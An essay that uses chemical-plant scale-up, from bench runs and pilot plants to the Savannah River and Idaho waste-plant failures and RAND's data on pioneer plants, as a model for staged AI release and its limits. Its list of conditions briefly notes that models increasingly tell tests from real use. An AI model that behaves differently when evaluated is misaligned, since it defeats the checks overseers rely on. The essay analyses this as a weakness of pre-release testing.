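# Bench, Pilot and Demonstration Plants as a Model for Staged AI Release

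## Plant trials, AI releases and the argument that links them

Companies that make fuels, chemicals and metals seldom build a full-size plant straight from a laboratory result. They first test a new process in small equipment, then in a working miniature of the plant, and often then in a larger plant that they run for weeks. They pay for a commercial plant only after these trials. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now release some of their new models in a similar order, first to their own staff, then to a few partners, then to a limited group of customers, and finally to the public.

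People in both fields reason that if the trials in such a sequence go well, going ahead at full size is justified. Whether that inference holds for an AI model depends on what a plant trial establishes and on what has to be true for the result to carry over.

### From the bench to the demonstration plant

A *bench run* is a laboratory-scale test of a process, usually a short test of one step. A *pilot plant* is a small working version of the process that engineers build to learn how the process behaves and to collect design data. A *demonstration plant* is larger, near commercial scale, and is meant to show that the whole process runs reliably. *Scale-up* means using the behaviour of a smaller plant to design a larger one and predict how it will behave. This is difficult partly because some physical properties change with size. For example, a large tank has much less surface per litre than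 a flask.

Engineers use pilot plants to run a process continuously, measure yields and reagent consumption, estimate costs, gather data for environmental permits, test construction materials and make samples for customers. Gertenbach and Cooper, who design and run pilot plants at the Colorado firm Hazen Research, list these uses in *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot* (2009). They quote Leo Baekeland, the inventor of Bakelite: "Commit your blunders on a small scale; make your profits on a large scale." They also advise building the pilot as a scaled-down commercial plant rather than as scaled-up laboratory apparatus.

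How small a pilot plant should be is a matter of judgement, and Gertenbach and Cooper know of no rule of thumb. A smaller pilot costs less to run, but a larger one is closer in scale to the commercial plant. In *Reactor Scale-up from Lab to Commercial*, Lattner, an engineer at ExxonMobil Chemical, asks what is the smallest thing a company can build and still learn what it needs to design the commercial reactor.

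Biorefineries, which turn plant matter into fuels and chemicals, have unusually definite size criteria for pilot and demonstration plants. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Integrated Biorefineries* (2016) defines a pilot plant as one that handles at least one dry ton of feedstock a day, and a demonstration plant as one between one-fiftieth and one-tenth the size of the first commercial-scale plant. Operators of a demonstration plant have to prove the heat integration and all the recycle streams (material sent back to an earlier step) over more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous operation. The length of the run matters because impurities can build up slowly in a recycle stream.

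Engineers developed the Kansai Mitsubishi process, which removes carbon dioxide from the flue gas of power stations, in stages. According to *Understanding Scales and Capture Rates for Point-Source Carbon Capture Technology Development* (2024), from the Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), laboratory work in the 1980s and 1990s led to a small pilot in Nagasaki that captured 10 tonnes a day in 2006. A large pilot in Alabama followed in 2011 at 500 tonnes a day, and a commercial demonstration in Texas in 2016 at about 5,000. Even the Texas plant treated only part of the gas from one coal-fired unit. Two proposed successors would capture roughly 11,800 and 34,000 tonnes a day, so a process can still need considerable scale-up after a successful "commercial demonstration".

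Other industries use the same words for different things. In oil processing, a bench unit typically holds less than a litre of catalyst, a pilot reactor between 1 and 100 litres, and a demonstration plant between 100 and 1,000. Polymer makers build pilots with 0.1% to 10% of full-scale throughput, mostly at the low end, according to *Pilot Plants Are Getting Smarter and Smaller* in the trade magazine Chemical Processing. In batch industries such as pharmaceuticals, demonstration means a *full-rate run*, meaning continuous operation over a long period at the plant's design feed rate. Some industries treat "pilot" and "demonstration" as synonyms. American law has a category between the two, the "large-scale pilot project" in the U.S. Code's *Carbon capture technology program* (2020). Such a project is beyond bench scale but has not yet been tested under real operating conditions at commercial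 scale. It must be big enough to validate scaling factors and to show how the major components interact.

### Three measures of a test

Because these names are so loose, "the pilot succeeded" means little until one knows what the pilot was like. The U.S. Department of Energy grades tests in a way that doesn't depend on the names. It borrowed the idea from NASA, which devised *technology readiness levels* in the 1970s, a nine-step scale running from a basic principle to a system in full operation. Department staff adapted the scale for a plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that is meant to turn radioactive tank waste into glass. The department later included the method in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2011), which it has since archived.

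*Technology Readiness Assessment of Department of Energy Waste Processing Facilities* (Alexander, Gerdes and colleagues, 2008) sets out the Hanford version, which grades each test on three measures. *Scale* is the size of the test equipment relative to the final plant. *Fidelity* is how closely the equipment matches the final plant's configuration. *Environment* is how realistic the test conditions are, which for a waste plant mostly depends on whether the test uses real waste or simulants, harmless mixtures made to resemble the waste.

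| Level | Scale | Fidelity | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Full | Identical to the final plant | Full range of real waste |
| 8 | Full | Identical | Limited range of real waste |
| 7 | Full | Similar in almost all respects | Simulants and some real waste |
| 6 | Between one-tenth and full | Similar | Simulants and some real waste |
| 5 | Under one-tenth | Similar | Simulants and some real waste |
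| 3–4 | Under one-tenth | Separate pieces | Simulants only |
| 1–2 | No equipment | On paper | None |

Between levels 5 and 7, only the size of the test changes. The step from 8 to 9 keeps the same size and equipment but tests the full range of real feed instead of a limited range.

Feed is important in this scheme because of the material the department handles. In slides with the same title, Alexander, Gerdes and colleagues (2007) contrasted the department's plants with those of the chemical industry. A chemical company buys uniform, well-defined feed, can adjust its process as it goes, and has usually built similar plants before. The waste in the Hanford tanks is variable and poorly characterized, operators must work on the plant by remote control, and the plant is one of a kind.

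The department uses the levels at a *gate*, a decision point between stages with stated conditions for continuing, holding or stopping. At Hanford, a technology was supposed to reach level 6 before it entered the plant's final design. The assessors reviewed 186 systems, identified 21 that were both essential and new in some way, and rated 14 of those below level 6. Alexander and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague performance requirements, tests on equipment that could not be scaled to the plant, and tests with feeds that did not represent actual operations.

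The grades are also ambiguous. A comment on the department's web page for the guide points out that most of the guide's tables require a "relevant" environment for level 7, but another requires an "operational" one. A separate list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, puts an "integrated pilot" at level 7, while the Hanford scale puts pilots at level 6 and British nuclear engineers put pilot scale at level 5. The Hanford scale also counts anything under a tenth of full size as laboratory scale, which would include most of the department's biorefinery demonstration plants.

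The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Guide to Technology Readiness Levels for the NDA Estate* (2014), written for the British sites, describes a more serious limit. A readiness level applies to a single item of plant in one setting. Mature items may still fail to work together, and equipment that is mature in one plant may not be mature in another that looks the same. An item's level can also fall if the conditions around it change.

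### Models, safeguards and releases

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence produced with help from more than a hundred experts, explains the basic terms. Today's models are networks of simple processing units, and the *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

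Most people use AI *systems*, which combine one or more models with other components, such as a chat window and web access. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Some of the added components are *safeguards*, which block or redirect harmful requests. One example is a classifier that screens users' messages and the model's answers. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a *universal* jailbreak works across many kinds of request.

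A developer can deploy a system internally, to its own staff, or externally, to outside users. A *limited preview* gives a small, selected group access to a model before others can use it. *General release* makes the system available to anyone who signs up or pays, or, if the developer publishes the weights, to anyone who downloads them. Developers can also test a model without giving outsiders access by running a *deployment simulation*, in which the new model responds to real past conversations and the developer uses the responses to estimate how often it will misbehave after release.

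The three measures designed for plants also fit a preview fairly well. Scale is the number of users and requests compared with the number after general release. Fidelity is whether the preview uses the same model, safeguards and tools that the public will get. Environment is who the users are and what they ask for.

### What "it ran well" means

The usual aim of a demonstration run is to prove *operational stability*, which means performance that stays within set limits, at full load, for as long as the system is meant to run. The limits must apply to a stated quantity, and the choice of quantity can change whether the system passes. NETL describes a hypothetical carbon-capture project that removes 95% of the carbon dioxide in the gas it treats. The figure falls to 89% when the emissions from supplying its steam and electricity are included. It is 30% for the whole power station, because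 most of the station's gas never enters the capture equipment. All three figures are for steady running, and outages or part-load operation can change them. An AI developer that reports a good preview has likewise chosen what to measure, such as uptime, customer satisfaction or the share of harmful requests that the system refused.

Stable operation does not establish that a plant is safe from rare disasters. A plant can hold its yield for 1,000 hours and still contain a fault that will cause an explosion once in thirty years, and its production record may show no trace of the fault. A *clean run*, a trial in which the failure people were looking for did not occur, provides some evidence about rare failures, but how much depends on the length of the run and the number of cases in it.

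Claiming that a model is stable is also different from claiming that it is safe against misuse. Bengio and colleagues separate the risks of malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks, from the risks of malfunction, which include unreliable behaviour and loss of human control. A model that competently helped every fraudster who asked would be stable and would not be malfunctioning in this sense, but it would do more harm the better it worked. Similarly, a plant manager worries about theft and sabotage but does not expect the demonstration run to show whether the plant is protected against them.

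### The inference in five conditions

The argument "The trials went well, so general release is justified" depends on five unstated conditions.

1. Behaviour at small scale predicts behaviour at large scale. For a plant, measurements in the pilot reactor must allow engineers to work out what will happen in the commercial one. For an AI system, the experience of a few thousand users must allow the developer to estimate what will happen with millions.

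2. The run is long enough, and has enough cases in it, to show slow failures and rare ones. Corrosion in a pipe is a slow failure. A dangerous answer that a model gives in one conversation out of a million is a rare one.

3. What people feed in after release resembles what they fed in during the trial. In a plant this is the feedstock, with its impurities and seasonal changes. In an AI system it is everything users type, upload or connect, including the requests of people who want to do harm.

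4. The system that goes out is the system that went through the trial, and it behaves as it did then. A developer may alter the model or its safeguards between preview and release, just as a builder may swap a pump. The second half of the condition would be an odd thing to ask of a reactor. It is there because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

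5. A failed trial does little harm, and the developer can undo a bad release. Undoing it means a *rollback*: replacing the released system with an earlier version, or withdrawing it.

The first four conditions concern how well the trial predicts what will follow, while the fifth concerns the consequences of a wrong prediction. The fifth can make up for some weakness in the others, since a developer that can withdraw a model within an hour needs less certainty beforehand than one that cannot withdraw it at all. How much each of the first four matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. A claim that the system will run steadily needs all four to hold, at least for ordinary use. A claim about rare accidents depends most on the number of cases in the trial, and a claim about misuse depends most on whether people in the preview made the kinds of requests that people will make once the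 system is open to everyone.

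## What changes between a bench run, a pilot plant and a full-rate demonstration

A plant's physics changes with its size, and a longer run gives slow processes time to act. A full-size plant that runs for an afternoon shows almost nothing about corrosion, while a laboratory reactor makes cooling look easier than it is at full size, even if it runs for a year. The inference from trials to release therefore needs one condition about scale and another about the length of the run.

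### How size changes a process

Many chemical reactions give off heat, and the plant has to remove it as fast as it appears. The reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, so heat production grows with volume. A simple vessel loses heat through its walls, so cooling grows with surface area. If engineers make a vessel ten times larger in every direction, it holds 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 10 × 10 = 100 times as much wall area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling area.

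The rate at which heat flows through a wall depends on the wall's area, the temperature difference across it and how easily it conducts. With a tenth of the area per litre, the same reaction needs ten times the temperature difference. If coolant 5 °C colder than the liquid was enough in the pilot, the full-size vessel needs coolant 50 °C colder, which the refrigeration may not be able to supply. When cooling falls short, the liquid warms up. As a rough rule, many reactions double in speed with every 10 °C, while cooling rises only in proportion to the temperature difference. Past a certain point, the cooling can't catch up and the reaction keeps accelerating. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and it destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Florida in 2007.

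Engineers can control the heat by putting cooling coils inside the vessel, pumping the liquid through a separate heat exchanger, or adding the ingredients more slowly. But then the large vessel is no longer just an enlarged copy of the small one, and the pilot has not tested the changes.

Mixing also gets harder with size. A stirrer can blend a flask in a second or two, but a large tank may need a minute or more. If the reaction is faster than the mixing, the liquid near the inlet gets too much of the fresh ingredient, and unwanted by-products form there. In *Scaleup Options and Risk*, Simard, an engineer at the biomass company Renmatix, names agitation as one of the most common difficulties, along with particle formation, separating liquids that do not mix, and trace impurities. Simard also repeats a trade saying that reactions take longer and run hotter in the commercial plant than in the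 pilot.

### Carrying results from one size to another

Engineers use *dimensionless numbers*, ratios of physical effects in which the units cancel out, to compare plants of different sizes. The best known is the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity, or stickiness. Flow is smooth when the number is low and turbulent when it is high. Two pipes of the same shape with the same Reynolds number have the same pattern of flow, even if one is as thin as a straw and the other is wide enough to crawl through. An engineer can therefore measure how a process depends on such a number in the pilot plant and use the result to design the full-size one.

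Three of these numbers matter for a stirred tank. If the stirrer has diameter D and turns N times a second, and the liquid has density ρ, viscosity μ and surface tension σ, then with g for gravity:

- Reynolds number = ρND²/μ, which indicates how turbulent the flow is.
- Froude number = N²D/g, which indicates how far the stirrer disturbs the surface, for instance by pulling air down into the liquid.
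- Weber number = ρN²D³/σ, which indicates how finely the stirrer breaks one liquid into drops within another.

D appears with a different power in each formula, so no single stirrer speed keeps all three numbers constant when the tank gets bigger. Suppose an engineer scales up a tank tenfold in every direction and uses the same liquid. The large stirrer must turn 100 times more slowly than the small one to keep the Reynolds number constant, about 3 times more slowly to keep the Froude number constant, and about 32 times more slowly to keep the Weber number constant.

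The engineer has the following options if the pilot's stirrer turns at 300 revolutions a minute. The figures assume turbulent flow at both sizes, where mixing takes a fixed number of turns and the power needed is proportional to N³D⁵ (N is the stirrer's speed and D is its diameter).

| Kept the same as in the pilot | Speed of large stirrer (turns per minute) | Mixing time compared with pilot | Power per litre compared with pilot |
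|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing time | 300 | Same | 100 times |
| Froude number | 95 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Power per litre | 65 | 4.6 times | Same |
| Weber number | 9.5 | 32 times | 0.3% |
| Reynolds number | 3 | 100 times | 0.01% |

Keeping the mixing time the same at full size would be ideal for the chemistry, but if the pilot had a 100-watt motor, the full-size version would need a 10-megawatt one. Matching both the Reynolds and Froude numbers would require a pilot liquid about 32 times less viscous than the real one, but the pilot has to use the real chemicals to show how they react.

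Engineers work out which effect limits the process, hold the number for that effect constant, and check how far the others drift. If a reaction takes five hours, it hardly matters that mixing now takes one minute instead of ten seconds. If the reaction takes one second, mixing is the main thing to get right. This works only as well as the engineers understand the process, because they can't hold constant a number for an effect they don't know about.

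### Solids, equipment and feed

Solids cause problems because the particles do not shrink along with the plant. Wood chips that pass through a 30-centimetre pipe will jam a 3-centimetre one, so pilot operators often grind or sieve their feed more finely than the commercial plant will. But powder that flows from a small hopper may pack so tightly under its own weight at the bottom of a tall silo that it stops flowing. A pilot may therefore be a harder test than the real plant in one respect and easier in another.

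The pilot may also use different kinds of equipment from the full-scale plant. Many pumps, valves and heat exchangers do not come in small sizes, particularly for high pressures and temperatures. According to Simard, engineers end up using available equipment in ways its makers never intended. Sometimes this creates problems that the large plant would not have. At worst, the pilot differs so much from the eventual plant that its results do not prove what the company wanted to prove.

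The feed also changes. A bench run may use a single drum of material, while a commercial plant takes in months of deliveries that vary in moisture, ash, sulphur and other impurities. Running the pilot for longer does not test for this variation if all the feed comes from the same pile. Engineers have to seek out bad feed, such as the wettest or dirtiest load the plant will have to accept.

### What only time shows

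Some failures are too slow to appear in a short run at any scale. A steel pipe that loses 1 millimetre of metal a year loses about 0.005 millimetres in two days, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error, and 0.11 millimetres in 1,000 hours. A catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up) that loses half its activity in a year loses 0.4% in two days and about 8% in 1,000 hours. Operators often compensate by raising the temperature, which can keep the plant's output steady while the catalyst decays, so they have to watch the temperature as well as the output.

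*Fouling* is the build-up of deposits on equipment. Scale in a heat exchanger acts as insulation and narrows the channels. The effect may be gradual for weeks and then become serious within a day, once a channel blocks and the others have to carry its flow.

Impurities in a recycle loop can also build up unseen. Most plants recycle unreacted material to avoid waste, and any impurity that does not react goes round with it. To limit the buildup, operators *purge* the loop by bleeding off a small share of the stream and replacing it with fresh feed.

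Suppose the feed brings in one unit of impurity on each pass and the purge removes 1% of the loop's contents. The impurity stops building up when the purge takes out as much as the feed brings in. That happens when the loop holds 100 units, because 1% of 100 is 1. In general, if the purge removes a fraction *p* on each pass, the loop holds this many units after *n* passes:

(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *p*

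If each pass takes an hour, a two-day run has 48 passes. With a 1% purge, the loop then holds about 38 units, or 38% of the final level. Suppose the catalyst stops working at 50 units. The plant reaches that level on pass 69, a little under three days in, so the two-day run ends without a fault about 21 hours before the plant would have failed.

The impurity takes about twelve and a half days to reach 95% of its final level, so the 1,000 hours that the Department of Energy asks of a biorefinery demonstration plant would be ample in this example. They would not be enough for a loop with a purge of only 0.1%, where the impurity eventually builds to 1,000 units but reaches only 63% of that after 1,000 hours. The right length for a run depends on the slowest process in the plant.

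Bench equipment often has no recycle loop. In Chemical Processing's *New ideas hatch in process development* (2005), Bipin Vora of the process-technology company UOP recommends "healthy skepticism" about bench results for this reason, and says that engineers can assess impurity build-up fully only in the pilot plant. David Edwards of Zeton adds that piloting always brings surprises, such as by-product accumulation, catalyst trouble and corrosion, and that computer models are poor at revealing them. Edwards acknowledges that Zeton's business is building pilot plants, but the recycle calculation supports his point, because a model includes only the impurities that somebody put into it.

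Engineers can try to save time with an accelerated test, in which they raise the temperature or add more of a suspected impurity. Raising the temperature is useful when it speeds up the same process that will occur in the plant. The test can be misleading if a different reaction dominates at the higher temperature, or if the engineers suspected the wrong impurity.

### Specifying and judging a long run

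The owners need to settle the terms of the test beforehand, because a requirement such as "the plant must run well for six weeks" lets people argue afterwards about what counts as running well. Suppose they require 1,000 hours at no less than 95% of the design feed rate, with the plant on stream (actually processing feed) at least 90% of the time. The operators then have about 1,111 hours, or 46 days, to complete the 1,000. A plant that only just passes will have processed 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of what it would have processed at full rate without stopping. Such a plant can lose money if the business plan assumed 90%.

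These terms would still let the operators do ten runs of 100 hours with short breaks between them. If they drained the recycle loop in each break, the impurity in the earlier example would never exceed 63% of its final level. So the owners should also limit the interruptions, for instance to three stops of no more than 24 hours each, with the loop kept full.

It is safer to apply product limits to every sample than to an average over the whole run, which can hide a bad final week. The final week is the best evidence of how the plant will behave in the months afterwards. The owners should also check whether the important measurements have levelled off by the end of the run. If the pressure needed to push gas through a filter has doubled in six weeks and is still climbing, the filter may well block in week ten, even if the product has been good so far.

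They also have to decide which events reset the count of operating hours. A local power cut reveals little about the process, so it is reasonable to pause the count and resume it later. But if the operators fit a nozzle made of a different metal, change the catalyst or raise the operating temperature, the earlier hours came from a somewhat different plant, and any that the change could have affected should no longer count. Replacing a worn seal with an identical one is a harder case. A strict owner would count it as a failure, since one purpose of the run is to find out how often seals wear out. It is best to agree on these rules before the run starts, because afterward nearly everyone involved wants the hours to count.

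Long trials are expensive, and skipping them can be sensible. Simard compares a company that builds several pilots and a demonstration plant with one that goes straight to commercial scale. The cautious company has a narrower range of outcomes, but it spends more and waits longer for revenue. In Simard's example the faster company does better on average, even after paying for repairs to a large plant that stands idle. Chemical Processing describes a survey of 30 North American companies in which 57% of the pharmaceutical respondents said their companies piloted every process, while makers of bulk chemicals mostly relied on a formal risk assessment to decide. Simard's comparison makes sense when the company can repair what goes wrong and afford the bill. Engineers at Savannah River also went from laboratory tests to full scale without a pilot plant, but their process could fill a tank of radioactive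 waste with explosive vapour.

### Savannah River: a warning in the first full-scale test

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which produced material for nuclear weapons, had about 34 million gallons (129 million litres) of radioactive waste in underground tanks. Most of the radioactivity was in a small part of the waste. The Department of Energy (DOE) wanted to separate that part and turn it into glass, so that it could dispose of the rest more cheaply. It chose *in-tank precipitation*, in which operators add sodium tetraphenylborate to a waste tank. The chemical combines with radioactive caesium to form a solid, which the operators filter out.

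The process was attractive because it could run in existing tanks. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1999), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, gives the original estimate as $32 million and three years, with a start in 1988. The main alternative would have cost about $700 million. The department started the plant in 1995, suspended the project in 1998 and spent $489 million on the process and related facilities.

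Operators had already tested the process in 1983 on about 500,000 gallons of real waste in Tank 48, the 1.3-million-gallon tank they later used for production. The caesium separated well. But while they were washing the solids with water, the tank gave off so much benzene, a toxic and explosive vapour, that readings exceeded the instrument's range for six hours. The site's reviewers declared the test a success and recommended investigating the benzene.

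*Savannah River Site In-Tank Precipitation Facility Benzene Generation* (Robinson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997), written by staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, describes what followed. Analysts at the site concluded that radiation was slowly breaking down the tetraphenylborate, and that the resulting benzene stayed trapped in the solid particles until water dissolved them. Experiments at the University of Florida in the mid-1980s seemed to support this, although the conditions were unlike those in the tank. In 1987 and again in 1994, the site's own laboratory tried and failed to reproduce the trapped benzene under conditions closer to those in the tank. The Georgia Institute of Technology also failed to reproduce it.

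These failures should have cast doubt on the explanation, but a committee at Westinghouse, the contractor, concluded in 1994 that the chemistry was well understood. By then people had partly forgotten the original warning. Two managers who joined the project in 1997 told GAO they had never heard about the six hours of off-scale readings.

Production began in September 1995, when operators added about 37,000 gallons of tetraphenylborate solution to Tank 48. This was more than they needed, because they had overestimated how much potassium, which also reacts with the chemical, was in the waste. In October and early November they ran the tank's mixing pumps three times and measured benzene peaks of 60, 160 and 320 parts per million, all below 3% of the concentration at which the vapour could burn. On 1 December they ran all four pumps together, despite a written recommendation not to. The reading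 rose quickly to 10.5% of that concentration, and they shut the pumps down.

The safety margin at a reading of 10.5% depended on the ventilation, which had a history of tripping off about once a week. The safety case assumed that if the ventilation failed, operators would have at least three days before the vapour could burn. Robinson and colleagues calculate that if it had failed on 1 December, a thin flammable layer would have formed above the liquid in about two minutes. The next March, benzene vapour, which is heavier than air, probably did form such a layer, less than a foot thick, while the average concentration in the tank remained much lower. Over the following months, operators removed about 8,500 kilograms of benzene from the tank. Most of it had at first stayed dissolved in the liquid, which Robinson and colleagues attribute to luck, since nobody had designed the tank to hold it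 there.

Radiation could not account for so much benzene. A catalyst in the waste was breaking down the tetraphenylborate far faster than radiation could. Researchers suspected copper and later palladium, and Westinghouse produced a similar breakdown in the laboratory with more heat and more copper. But the National Research Council judged in *Alternatives for High-Level Waste Salt Processing at the Savannah River Site* (2000) that the cause was still uncertain. In the tank, rapid breakdown had begun more than two months after the chemical was added, and no test had reproduced that delay.

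The earlier laboratory work had missed the reaction for several reasons. Much of it used non-radioactive simulants, which contain only the ingredients their makers know about. In later comparisons, simulants released benzene about ten times more slowly than real waste. Tank 48 also contained sludge and leftovers from the 1983 test, which made its chemistry unusually complicated. Few laboratory tests would have run long enough to include a two-month delay. The 1983 test is more troubling because it used real waste at the right scale and did show the danger. The people in charge had a convenient explanation for the result and did not follow up when that explanation failed.

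A DOE review team had pointed out in 1993 that Westinghouse was not following the normal practice of proving a process at pilot scale before production. DOE officials told GAO that a shortage of money had forced them to go directly from laboratory tests to full scale. Westinghouse later proposed to use the same chemistry in two 15,000-gallon tanks and finish each batch in about 24 hours, leaving much less time for benzene to build up. The National Research Council noted that with this design Westinghouse would work around the reaction without explaining it. The council recommended testing a sample of every batch of real waste beforehand, because the waste varied from tank to tank. Adu-Wusu, McCabe and Wilmarth report in *Destruction of Tetraphenylborate Via Wet Air Oxidation Technology* that Tank 48 still held about 240,000 gallons of material from the project years after it ended.

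### Idaho: an easier test in place of the hard one

The Integrated Waste Treatment Unit at the Idaho National Laboratory turns liquid radioactive waste into dry granules. Superheated steam and other gases keep a bed of hot particles moving, and the waste dries and reacts as it enters the bed. DOE had agreed with the state of Idaho to treat 900,000 gallons (3.4 million litres) of waste by the end of 2012.

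The original plan required the contractor to run the whole plant at close to its operating temperature, on a liquid simulant similar to the real waste, before DOE declared construction complete. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Startup of the Sodium-Bearing Waste Treatment Facility* (2016) reports that the department dropped this requirement in August 2010 and accepted a test with heated nitrogen gas at a much lower temperature. Officials argued that the nitrogen test would be enough when combined with experience from other plants and results from a one-tenth-scale prototype at Hazen Research. Staff told the auditors that the original test had seemed too slow, and that they had felt pressure to finish within the $571 million construction budget.

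The plant passed the nitrogen test, and DOE declared it complete in April 2012. In June the contractor began the simulant test, which DOE had postponed. On 16 June a pressure surge shut the plant down. Four filters meant to catch solids in the gas were held in place only by their own weight, and engineers realised they would have to bolt them down. The nozzles that fed liquid into the plant were wearing away. Engineers tried a ceramic insert, which cracked because its parts heated unevenly, and then coated the nozzles with a very hard metal.

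The nitrogen test had not revealed the worn nozzles because it put no liquid waste through them and never reached operating temperature. The prototype was more realistic, but it was a tenth of the size, and DOE later concluded that the Idaho plant differed too much from the others for their results to show that it was ready. The Inspector General thought that the original test might have exposed the design flaws while the project was still under the stricter management rules for construction. The plant would still have needed the repairs, but the department had to decide whether to accept it without an accurate picture of its condition.

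The repairs took more than a decade. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2019) reports spending of $416 million since April 2012, on top of the $571 million for construction. Engineers went back to small-scale work, and the Associated Press (2017) reported progress in tests of a key component at Hazen Research. A new contractor worked in four phases: identify the problems, make the changes, confirm them in tests, and try a small amount of real waste. The plan included a 60-day performance test on simulant. DOE also added a milestone to its rules that keeps certain projects under review after construction until they are fully operational. Officials told GAO they created it largely because of the Idaho plant.

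The final simulant run was under way by February 2022 (American Nuclear Society, *Final test run begins on Idaho’s IWTU after supply chain delays*, 2022). On 11 April 2023, almost eleven years after the pressure surge, operators fed in radioactive waste for the first time. Total spending was by then close to $1.5 billion (Barber, *IWTU begins radioactive waste operations in Idaho*, 2023). The first mixture was 10% waste and 90% simulant (DOE Office of Environmental Management, 2023). The plan was to keep that mixture for about 45 days and then increase the share of waste gradually, but the plant was running on undiluted waste within six weeks.

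Simulants worked much better at Idaho than they had at Savannah River. Loose filters and worn nozzles are mechanical faults, and a harmless liquid with roughly the right properties will expose them as well as real waste would, without contaminating the plant. But a simulant will contain an unknown catalyst only by accident. Starting with one part waste to nine parts simulant was a way to look for such surprises while the plant held little radioactive material.

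Even then the plant did not run steadily at first. It had converted 21,000 gallons of waste after two and a half months with intermittent pauses, according to *IWTU has converted 21,000 gallons of waste so far, DOE says* (ExchangeMonitor, 2023). Running continuously at the early feed rate of 1.6 gallons a minute, it could have treated that much undiluted waste in about nine days. *IWTU solidifies about 400K gallons of sodium-bearing waste at Idaho lab* (Barber, 2026) reported a total of about 400,000 gallons by the middle of 2026. At that average pace, the whole job would take about seven years from the 2023 start.

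## How well development work has predicted the performance of new plants

The two government projects at Savannah River and Idaho show how trials can mislead people, but finding out how often new plants disappoint, and which kinds do, takes a larger set of plants with known results. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put one together for the Department of Energy around 1980. The department was about to subsidise plants that make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, and wanted to know how far to trust the forecasts for them.

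The RAND report *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) analysed 44 commercial plants in the United States and Canada, using data from 34 companies. The plants made chemicals, refinery products and minerals, and cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars. The companies supplied more than 400 items of information on each plant, on condition that RAND published nothing that could identify the plant.

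RAND asked companies for fairly large plants with some new technology, plus a few standard ones for comparison, and left the final choice to them, so the sample was not random. It also asked them not to pick a plant just because its costs or output had differed from expectations. The averages therefore describe plants that were more innovative than usual.

### Output in the second half-year

RAND had performance data for 43 of the plants. It calculated each plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up as a percentage of design capacity. It left out the first six months because new plants often need that long for repairs and adjustments. Planners usually assume that a plant will then produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity, with the rest lost to maintenance.

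The 43 plants averaged 72% of their design capacity, and 22 missed the 85% goal. Nearly a quarter produced no more than half of their design capacity. The companies later gave up on reaching full output at many of these plants, and most of them reported losing money.

| Plants | Number | Average output, months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 72% |
| No steps new to commercial use | 9 | 94% |
| One or more new steps | 34 | 66% |
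| Mainly liquids or gases | 28 | 84% |
| Mainly solids | 15 | 49% |

Only two of the 15 solids plants reached 85%.

Low output is expensive because the owners have to pay for the whole plant however little it makes. In RAND's example of a $1.6 billion shale-oil plant, the owners could earn a 15% return by selling oil at just under $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85% of capacity. At 50% they would need more than $60. They would need more than $50 even if the plant ran at 30% for only its first three years and at 90% for the next 17.

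The companies also underestimated construction costs. Their earliest estimates averaged 49% of the eventual cost, even after RAND removed the effects of inflation, new regulations and bad luck. Managers sometimes rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back to be reduced, which usually put it even further from the actual cost.

### The performance equation

Merrow and colleagues compared performance with about two dozen characteristics of the plants and their development. Four of these together accounted for 90% of the variation in output (an R² of 0.90):

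Output (% of design capacity) = 85.77 − 9.69*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.12*W* − 17.91*S*

- *N* is the number of process steps that include technology new to commercial use.
- *B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balances that come from data on earlier commercial plants.
- *W* is the difficulty that engineers had with waste handling during development, from 0 (none) to 5 (major).
- *S* is 1 if the plant mainly handles solids and 0 if it doesn't.

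Heat and mass balances are equations for the energy and material that enter and leave each step of a plant's process. Engineers need them to size each piece of equipment. If they have no data from a similar plant, they have to calculate the balances from theory.

Here is the calculation for two imaginary plants:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 85.77 | 85.77 |
| New steps | 3, so −29.07 | 1, so −9.69 |
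| Balances from earlier plants | 30%, so +9.90 | 70%, so +23.10 |
| Waste difficulty | 3, so −12.36 | 1, so −4.12 |
| Material | Solids, so −17.91 | Liquids, so 0 |
| Predicted output | About 36% | About 95% |

The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output better than the share of steps that were new or the share of the money spent on new steps. Merrow and colleagues think this is because the steps form a chain, so a failure in one can stop the whole plant. If three new steps each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three will be working at once only about 73% of the time.

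The importance of the balances surprised the RAND team. New steps alone explained about 45% of the variation, and adding the balances raised this to 80%. The team suspected that the balances partly reflected where in the plant the new steps were. If only the last of ten steps is new, engineers can use existing data for nearly everything before it, but if the first step is new, they have to guess what it will send to the other nine.

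The equation's predictions were within 10 percentage points for about three-quarters of the plants, and within 20 points for all but one. But RAND chose the four characteristics and calculated their weights using the same 43 plants, so its errors would probably be larger for other plants. The waste ratings are also somewhat subjective, and the engineers who gave them already knew how their plants had performed. The equation gives unrealistic results at the extremes. It predicts 119% for a liquids plant with no new steps, no waste problems and complete data, and less than zero for a solids plant with six new steps, no data and the worst waste rating.

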